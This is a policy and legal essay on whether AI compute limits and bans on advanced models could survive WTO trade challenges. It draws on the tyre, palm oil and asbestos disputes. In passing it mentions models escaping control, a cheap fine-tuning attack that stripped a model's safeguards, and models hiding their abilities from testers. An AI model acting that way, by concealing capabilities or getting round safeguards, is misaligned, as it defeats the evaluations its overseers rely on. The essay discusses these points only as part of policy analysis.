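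Posner also suggested that when nobody knows the probability, one can start from the cost of the precaution and calculate how large the risk would have to be to justify it. On his valuation of human extinction at $600 trillion, a compute limit that cost $6 billion a year would be worth having if it removed an annual extinction risk of one in 100,000. The government would need good reason to think the risk was higher than that, but would not need to know the exact probability. This is an easier question, though still a hard one, and a complainant would attack the $600 trillion figure.

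In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised strong forms of the precautionary principle, under which governments should regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He objected that regulation creates risks too. Strict testing of medicines protects patients from side effects, but some patients die waiting for a drug that would have saved them. Taken literally, the principle forbids both approving the drug and delaying it. Sunstein argued that people overlook this because they concentrate on whichever danger is easiest to picture.

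The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, applies similar criticisms to AI. Its *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) warns that precaution can distort priorities, justify protectionism and stifle innovation, and prefers rules for specific uses of AI to general ones. A complainant could propose such rules as its less restrictive alternative. They would suit a danger from one kind of use much better than the danger of a model escaping control, which could happen whatever its customers use it for.

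Sunstein rejected some forms of precaution, but in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007) he argued that governments should take precautions against catastrophic worst cases even when they cannot reliably estimate the probability. People often underestimate the expected loss from such cases, and politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later. He also distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Under uncertainty, it can be reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome.

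This version avoids the paralysis because it applies only to catastrophes and requires governments to consider the precaution's downsides, including the dangers it creates. It is a much better guide than "better safe than sorry" for a respondent defending limits on AI. It could support a limit without establishing that the limit is preferable to a less burdensome measure that addresses the same worst case. A WTO panel would ask a similar question about alternatives anyway.

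### When a tiny chance could justify anything

Druzin and colleagues base their case for a duty to regulate AI on the premise that the risk of extinction is "non-zero". They cite Posner, and also the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that even a small probability of existential catastrophe could matter a great deal in practice. The obvious objection is that almost anything has a non-zero chance of ending in disaster.

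Bostrom himself set out the problem in a 2009 paper, *Pascal's Mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for a man's wallet and promises to return the next day with many times the money. The man thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the mugger can keep raising the promised sum until the expected gain exceeds what is in the wallet. If large enough stakes can outweigh any probability, however small, a government could justify banning any product by describing a terrible enough accident. The salmon panel raised a milder form of this worry when it said that if remote risks were enough, every import ban would be justified.

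One reply is that the harm has an upper limit if only living people count. A one in a trillion chance of killing eight billion people gives 0.008 expected deaths, which would justify very little. The objection still holds if the calculation includes everyone who might be born in the future, as some philosophers think it should. The calculation in the hormones footnote used the number of people living in the EU in 1995, and a respondent would be wise to count only living people too.

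A better reply for legal purposes is that the mugger has no evidence. Only his own word supports his promise, so the requirement of an ascertainable risk excludes it before anyone multiplies the probability by the stakes. A respondent that claimed only that the risk is "non-zero" would fail for the same reason, but one with test results supporting its account of the danger would be in a stronger position.

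The respondent could also deny that the probability is tiny, since forecasters and specialists have estimated it at well above one in a million. Those estimates are unreliable, but so is a complainant's claim that the probability is negligible.

### Lives that a limit could cost

Sunstein's warning applies directly to AI, because a limit might delay medical or safety benefits. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026, gives unusually good evidence of one such benefit. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists without it. Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without, and did not raise more false alarms.

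Cancers diagnosed between screenings were also 12 per cent less common in the AI group, though this difference was not statistically significant. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died, and finding a cancer earlier does not always save a life. Even so, a country that kept such a system out of its hospitals would give up something of real medical value.

Neither of the two laws considered here would keep out software that reads mammograms, because it needs only a minute fraction of 10^26 operations to train and does not exceed human ability across a broad range of tasks. The trial is therefore no evidence of what patients would lose under a compute limit. To prove such a loss, a complainant would need a study in which a model above the threshold helped patients more than the best model below it.

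Larger models might still speed up research into new treatments, which probably accounts for most of the benefit that a limit would forgo. If a limit caused a three-year delay in treatments that would save 100,000 lives a year, 300,000 lives would be lost. If the limit also removed all of the assumed extinction risk, it would save more lives in expectation than the delay lost at an extinction probability of one in 10,000, but far fewer at one in 10 million. A complainant that made this argument would also be relying on models that nobody has built, and a panel should demand the same quality of evidence from the complainant as from the respondent.

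The health exceptions do not explicitly require a measure to save lives on balance. But a complainant could argue that a measure does not "protect" human life if it causes more deaths than it prevents, and could point out that the asbestos tribunals considered whether the substitutes were less dangerous. The respondent could answer that governments routinely accept such trade-offs. As AEI notes, American regulators keep a new drug off the market until its developer has tested it extensively, although some patients may need it sooner. That answer would be more convincing if the respondent had estimated in its own risk assessment how many deaths the limit might cause and explained why it accepted them.

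## Proving that a limit would prevent a harm that has never occurred

If a panel accepts that an AI danger is real, the respondent must still show that its limit reduces that danger. It cannot do so by comparing the number of catastrophes before and after the law took effect, because there have been none. The WTO's most useful ruling on how to prove in advance that a measure will contribute to its objective is Brazil – Retreaded Tyres.

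### Brazil's ban on retreaded tyres

Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres (used tyres with a new tread) to reduce its piles of waste tyres, which catch fire and breed mosquitoes that carry dengue and malaria. The European Communities (EC) challenged the ban in *Brazil–Retreaded Tyres*.

The panel reasoned that without imported retreads, Brazilian drivers would buy either new tyres, which last longer, or tyres retreaded in Brazil, which reuse local casings. Either way, Brazil would throw away fewer tyres and mosquitoes would have fewer places to breed. The panel checked whether Brazilian used tyres were good enough to retread and whether Brazil had the factories to retread them. It did not estimate how many waste tyres the ban would avoid, or by when.

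The EC argued on appeal that the panel should have quantified the ban's effect. The WTO Appellate Body disagreed in 2007. It looked for a "genuine relationship of ends and means" and held that a panel may assess a measure's contribution in words or in numbers, though it remarked that estimates would have been very useful.

An import ban restricts trade as much as any measure can, so the Appellate Body said a panel could hardly find one necessary unless it was apt to make a "material" contribution to its objective. Brazil aimed to reduce the risk as far as possible and suggested that a marginal contribution was therefore enough, but the Appellate Body disagreed. A government that aims for zero risk from AI therefore still has to show that its law removes more than a marginal part of the risk.

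Paragraph 151 of the ruling is the most helpful to an AI regulator. The Appellate Body recognised that some measures, such as those against climate change or slow-developing diseases, take time to show results. A government can defend them with projections, or by reasoning from "a set of hypotheses that are tested and supported by sufficient evidence".

The word "tested" sets a demanding standard. Brazil's hypotheses concerned things that already existed, such as casings and factories. A government that feared the misuse of AI would need to support at least four hypotheses: that the dangerous ability rises with whatever measure the law uses, that the models left on the market lack this ability, that people denied a restricted model will not get an equivalent elsewhere, and that fewer people with the ability means fewer deaths. Researchers can test the first two on today's models. The third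 and fourth are harder to study because they depend on how markets and criminals behave.

### Palm oil and a risk that nobody can observe

*EU–Palm Oil* is closer to AI because nobody could trace the harm in that case to its cause. The EU wanted renewable energy to make up 14 per cent of the energy used in transport by 2030. It capped the share that could come from fuel made from food crops and phased out fuel from any crop with a high risk of "indirect land use change". If a farmer switches a field from food to fuel, somebody still has to grow the food, and may clear a forest in another country to do it. The clearing releases carbon, but no inspector can link it to a particular litre of biodiesel. The EU classified only palm oil as high-risk.

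Malaysia objected that the EU could neither observe nor measure this effect. The WTO panel in *European Union and Certain Member States* (2024) answered that the risk followed from known facts. Farmland is limited, so farmers can meet extra demand for fuel crops only by raising yields, farming new land or replacing other crops. Potential yields were rising by about 1 per cent a year at most, and world demand for food was growing too. Economists' models gave widely varying estimates of the resulting emissions, but the panel thought this made the size of the risk uncertain, not its existence. It asked only whether the EU had a "reasonable basis" for its conclusion.

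The panel also adopted a test from an earlier dispute over Turkish rules on medicines. Under that test, a government that invokes a general exception must identify "some degree of probability" that the risk exists. There is no fixed threshold, but the defence becomes harder if the risk looks theoretical or hypothetical. The test seems a little stricter than the hormones rulings, which required only that a risk be possible, and it concerns the health exception itself, so a complainant in an AI case would surely quote it. Saying that a catastrophe could happen would not be enough, so the respondent should describe, at least in words, how likely it thinks one is and why.

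The panel applied the contribution test generously. Nobody could quantify what the phase-out would achieve, but the panel inferred that it was apt to make a material contribution because its design reduced European demand for high-risk fuel. The panel concluded that the phase-out met the terms of Article XX(b).

The EU still lost on the opening clause because it had not updated its evidence. Its classification of palm oil relied on data from 2008 to 2016. EU law required a first review of that data by 30 June 2021, but the review was still unfinished when the parties filed their last submissions. The EU blamed the pandemic, but the WTO panel wanted a specific explanation of how the pandemic had prevented the work. One panellist dissented and would have found the phase-out itself to be a disguised restriction on trade.

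A panel ruled largely for the EU on a parallel Indonesian complaint, but again found faults in how the EU had prepared, published and administered its rules (The Jakarta Post, *WTO favours EU over Indonesia on palm oil restrictions*, 2025). The European Commission adopted its review on 20 January 2026, according to the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026*, 2026). The review was more than four and a half years late. In March, Indonesia asked for permission to retaliate, and the EU objected and requested arbitration (EEAS, *EU Statements as Delivered at the Special DSB Meeting, 19 March 2026*, 2026).

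### The case for a compute limit

The respondent would first argue that a limit on computation is practical. A developer can calculate how much computation a training run will use before starting it, and officials can check the figure against the chips involved. Scholefield and colleagues quote researchers who call computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", and report that the other things a government might limit are worse suited. The quality of training data has no standard measure, a model's architecture is hard to quantify, and its abilities are hard to predict before training. Since abilities tend to rise with computation, a limit on computation is the only one a government can apply before the danger exists.

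The palm oil panel accepted an indirect measure of this kind. The EU calculated what share of a crop's recent expansion had taken place on forest and wetland, and used this in place of measured emissions from indirect land use change. It treated a crop as high-risk if the share was above 10 per cent. Malaysia wanted the EU to use the total area instead. The panel thought the share better captured the effect of one more unit of demand, which was the risk the EU cared about. A panel can therefore accept an indirect measure if it tracks the risk that the law targets.

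### How quickly the number goes out of date

The complainant would reply that a fixed limit on computation will not match the danger for long. Scholefield and colleagues note that more efficient algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a given model. An ability that takes more than 10^26 operations to train when the law passes may later take fewer, and the law would then allow a model that has it.

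Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer needs only a sixth of the computation used a year earlier to produce an equally capable model. If that rate continues, developers will be able to train increasingly capable models without exceeding a limit fixed at 10^26 operations.

| Years after the law passes | Operations needed to match a model at the original limit | What 10^26 operations would have taken when the law passed |
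|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.2 × 10^28 |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 7.8 × 10^29 |

The computation needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every four and a half months. If the limit stayed the same for three years, developers could legally sell models as capable as those that would have needed more than 200 times the permitted computation when the law passed. If a government neglected its review for as long as the EU did, the limit would be too high by a factor of more than 3,000.

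The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the limit. Scholefield and colleagues cite one proposal for a yearly international meeting to revise it and another for revisions every couple of months. Yearly revisions would leave the limit up to six times too high just before each change, while revisions every two months would leave it at most about a third too high.

But a limit restricts more trade as it falls. To hold ability constant, it would have to drop from 10^26 to 10^23 operations within four years. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), a policy paper on models whose weights anyone can download, notes that the European Commission uses 10^23 operations as a sign that a model counts as general-purpose at all. At that level the limit would cover many ordinary commercial products, and the respondent would have to show that each reduction still removed a danger.

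A better answer for the respondent is that even a fixed limit delays dangerous capabilities. Suppose developers would otherwise train a model with 10^27 operations. With sixfold yearly gains in efficiency, a model trained at the 10^26 limit would match that model a little over 15 months later. The delay could be a material contribution if somebody used it, for example, to screen orders for synthetic DNA or strengthen hospitals' computer networks. The government would need to show that this work was under way.

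The respondent could add that the limit might also slow algorithmic progress, because developers need computing power to test new methods. This argument is less convincing because the limit applies to a single model. A company could use the same chips for a hundred experiments of 10^25 operations each and never reach the limit.

Computation spent after the main training run is another problem. Scholefield and colleagues report disagreement about whether a threshold should count later improvements to a model or the computation it uses to answer questions. Gomes points out that the changes that most worry regulators, which remove a model's safeguards, take very little computation. In an experiment Gomes cites, researchers compromised a commercial model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents.

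On this evidence, a government would probably fail to show that a permanent limit of 10^26 makes a material contribution to preventing misuse, unless it could prove that models just below the limit lacked the dangerous ability. It has a much better chance with a temporary limit that is frequently revised, because it has to show only that the limit delays misuse.

### Arguing over the model ban

A model ban avoids this problem because it applies regardless of how much computation went into a system. The respondent could also reason from the ban's design, as the palm oil panel did, and argue that prohibiting sales of such a system prevents anyone in the country from buying one and misusing it.

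The complainant would object that the ban covers far more than the danger. For example, a system might outdo people at law, accounting, translation and medical diagnosis but have no training in laboratory biology and no internet access. The ban would keep it off the market without any evidence that it could help to kill anybody. The respondent's best reply is that broad ability is itself dangerous, because a system that learns quickly can acquire whatever its developer left out. Researchers could test this by trying to teach such a system the missing biology. Without such a result, the respondent would be relying on an untested hypothesis.

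Defining the banned class is as much of a problem. A court would need to know which humans a system must outperform, and at how many tasks. A ban based on the average adult may already cover models on sale, while one based on the best specialist in every field may cover nothing until long after models become dangerous. Systems would also have to be tested against the definition, and Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the wording of a prompt can significantly change a system's score. Whether a model is legal could then depend on which laboratory's questions were used.

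A ban can still be defensible, but these points affect the weighing. The larger the number of harmless products a ban removes, the more trade it restricts for the same gain in safety, and the easier it is for the complainant to propose a narrower rule.

Gomes objects more fundamentally that restricting access can make people less safe. People who cannot get a model through supervised channels may turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or models downloaded to their own machines, where nobody monitors them. The paper cites an American prosecution over a network that smuggled at least $160 million of advanced AI chips between October 2024 and May 2025. It also cites a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools.

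This evidence shows that people get round restrictions, but not that restrictions increase the total danger. We can infer little from employees who defy an office rule about how many people would break a criminal law to obtain a banned model. The argument also depends on an equivalent model existing elsewhere, so it is strong against a ban on systems that foreign developers already offer for download, but weak against a ban on systems that nobody has built.

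Malaysia made a similar argument about palm oil. Oil palms yield more per hectare than rapeseed, so European drivers who switched to rapeseed fuel might cause more land to be cleared. The panel accepted that some substitution might happen but found its extent hard to predict. It did not reject the phase-out for that reason, and it treated regular review of the data as the way to catch the problem. An AI regulator could answer Gomes by tracking how many people moved to unsupervised models after the ban.

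### One country's limit and a worldwide danger

A complainant would also argue that a limit in one country cannot stop an AI catastrophe that begins in another. When Malaysia challenged the EU's palm oil rules, the EU told the panel that they hardly restricted trade because they affected only "a drop in the ocean" of world palm oil production. This undermined the EU's own case, and Malaysia asked how the rules could then do much for the climate. A small country defending an AI limit should likewise avoid telling a panel that its market is too small to matter.

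The WTO panel rejected the objection. It held in paragraph 7.357 that when a problem is global, a panel cannot judge one measure by one member on its quantified effect worldwide. It assessed the phase-out against a more modest objective, limiting the emissions risk associated with crop-based fuels, and European demand clearly affected that risk. It also found a sufficient connection between the EU and land cleared abroad, because climate change is inherently global.

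The comparison with climate works for some AI dangers. Every tonne of carbon a country avoids emitting reduces warming slightly, whatever its neighbours do. Misuse at home is an even easier case for the respondent. If a criminal would have used a local subscription to attack a local hospital, a limit on local supply can prevent that attack even if no other country acts, unless the criminal could download an equally capable model.

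A country that merely refused to buy a model built abroad would still suffer if the foreign laboratory lost control of it, or if a customer in another country used it to release a pathogen. The country's limit might reduce the developer's income, but a panel would want evidence that this slowed development, and a country with a small market would struggle to provide it.

A country that builds such systems can contribute more by stopping. Suppose ten countries each run an independent 1 per cent risk a year of losing control of a system. The chance that at least one loses control in a given year is 9.6 per cent. If one country stops, that chance falls to 8.6 per cent, a reduction of about a tenth. This could well count as a material contribution, but the reduction disappears if the laboratories move to one of the other nine countries.

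In a model ban, the ban on domestic development does the most to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Trade law barely restricts that part, because a development ban keeps out no imports. A complainant would attack the ban on selling foreign models, which mainly helps prevent domestic misuse. The respondent should defend each part by the danger it reduces, and should not claim that a sales ban will prevent human extinction.

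A government would also strengthen its case by presenting the limit as part of a larger effort. In the tyre case, the Appellate Body gave weight to Brazil's other measures, including a ban on importing used tyres and a duty on manufacturers and importers of new tyres to dispose of five waste tyres for every four new ones. A government that limited AI at home, tested models and negotiated for a treaty could argue that each step supported the others. A treaty still under negotiation might never be concluded, so the government would have to rely mainly on its domestic measures.

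### Would controlled use be enough?

Canada argued in *EC–Asbestos* that France should have let people use asbestos under controls. For AI, the closest counterparts to controlled use are testing before release, licensing, monitoring and staged access. The respondent would have to answer whichever of these the complainant proposed. In *Brazil–Retreaded Tyres*, the WTO Appellate Body said that an alternative may be unavailable for reasons such as prohibitive costs or substantial technical difficulties.

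Uncertainty about an alternative measure can help the respondent. The EC suggested that Brazil shred its waste tyres and bury them in controlled landfills. The panel rejected this alternative because it could not conclude that shredding solved the problem, since the evidence of leaching, fires and mosquitoes did not clearly distinguish shredded tyres from whole ones. A complainant that proposes a new safety test as an alternative to a limit on AI would therefore need more than the hope that the test will work. But the panel had evidence that landfills were hazardous, so a respondent should have some evidence that the test misses dangers.

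Testing before release would target a known danger more precisely than a compute limit, because it could stop a small model that helps novices with pathogens and admit a large one that does not. The respondent would quote AISI's statement, reported by Scholefield and colleagues, that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. The complainant could answer with Righetti's view that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge probably is safe in that respect. That inference holds only if the model showed its full ability on the test. The respondent would need to show that current models can hide an ability from testers, and evidence that they often recognise tests only partly supports that claim.

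Licensing is probably the strongest alternative to a ban. In the version that Scholefield and colleagues attribute to Miotti and Wasil, developers must supply "affirmative evidence of safety", and the regulator can refuse a license if it is not satisfied. A government could make such a system as strict as it liked and still leave developers a route to market, which a ban would close. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty under which models above a compute threshold would need rigorous oversight and a network of safety institutes could pause development. A complainant could point out that even researchers who take extinction seriously proposed something milder than prohibition.

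The respondent could say that no regulator can yet judge such evidence reliably. That reply works for a compute limit, which officials can apply with only arithmetic. It works badly for the model ban, because officials have to test a system's abilities to know whether the ban covers it. The complainant will ask why tests good enough to enforce a ban are not good enough to grant a licence.

Monitoring means watching how customers use a model and cutting off those who misuse it. It is practical when the model runs on the supplier's own computers. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can watch how they use the model, so monitoring does almost nothing to reduce the risk of misuse. It also detects some harms too late. A supplier can suspend an account after a suspicious series of questions about viruses, but the customer may already have the answers.

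Staged access would give a model first to vetted users, such as hospitals and security firms, and to the public only after a period without serious incidents. This would reduce misuse considerably, because the model would have far fewer users and the supplier would know who they were. Someone could still steal the weights. A first stage without serious incidents would also be little evidence of how the general public would use the model, since vetted users are the people least likely to attempt mass murder.

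A good complainant would propose all four alternatives together. In the tyre case, the panel considered the EC's alternatives collectively as well as one by one, so a respondent could not defeat the package by finding a gap in each part. It would have to identify a danger that none of them prevents. Downloadable weights are the clearest example, but the complainant could respond by adding a ban only on their release. Loss of control in the laboratory is another, but a compute limit that applies only to supply would not prevent it either.

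An alternative measure has to make an equivalent contribution to the government's objective. If the respondent proves only that its limit delays dangerous models by about 15 months, the complainant will argue that licensing only has to achieve the same delay. Weak proof of the limit's contribution therefore makes alternatives easier to defend. The respondent could invoke its right to choose a high level of protection, but that argument is awkward for a government whose own law does not achieve that level.

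Under *EU–Palm Oil*, the respondent has one more reply. The panel distinguished an alternative, which would make the existing measure redundant, from a complementary measure, which could work alongside it with both contributing. For example, a subsidy for solar panels is not an alternative to emission standards for scooters. If licensing would catch some dangerous models and a compute limit would catch others, the respondent could argue that the two are complementary. That argument is much stronger if the respondent already requires both.

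The complainant could object that almost no measure would count as an alternative under this reasoning, since two safeguards nearly always protect better than one. It could add that the panel did this analysis under the TBT Agreement, where Malaysia bore the burden of proof, and then applied the result to the health exception, where the responding government bears it. A future panel might expect more from the respondent.

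### Designing a limit that a government can defend

A compute limit would be easier to defend if it triggered testing instead of banning models outright. Models above the limit would stay off the market until tests showed that they lacked the named ability, and a model below it would lose its exemption if tests showed that it had the ability. This would answer much of the complaint about algorithmic progress. The law should say whether the limit counts computation spent after the main training run, and it should require developers to disclose how much computation they used so that the government does not depend on outside estimates.

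The release procedure has to work from the first day. The EU allowed producers to certify palm oil as low-risk, but the WTO panel found that the rules lacked elements that palm oil fuel needed to obtain a certificate, which was another reason the defence failed. An AI law that provided for the release of safe models from its limits would need published tests, approved laboratories and a procedure open to foreign developers.

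A statute banning AI models should replace "exceeds human cognitive ability" with a list of abilities connected to deaths. For each ability, it should name the tests and the group of people whose performance sets the standard. That would make the ban narrower than some of its supporters want, but they could keep the broader wording in rules on domestic development, where trade law matters least.

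Either measure needs a timely review that uses current data, because missing a deadline in its own law badly hurt the EU's case. For a compute limit, a review every few months would be reasonable. Before the law passes, the government should publish the hypotheses behind it and what would prove them wrong. If the law covers goods, the government should also notify the WTO of the draft and invite comments. The WTO panel found that the EU had failed to do this.

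Exemptions need as much care as the limit itself. Brazil exempted its Mercosur partners from its tyre ban after a tribunal of that South American trade bloc ruled against the ban. The WTO Appellate Body found the ban "necessary", but Brazil still lost under the opening clause because the tribunal's ruling, its reason for the exemption, had nothing to do with health. A government that joined an international AI coalition might want to exempt the other members' models. Coalition membership alone would not justify the exemption, but the government could defend it if those countries tested models to the same standard and the same exemption was open to any country that did so.
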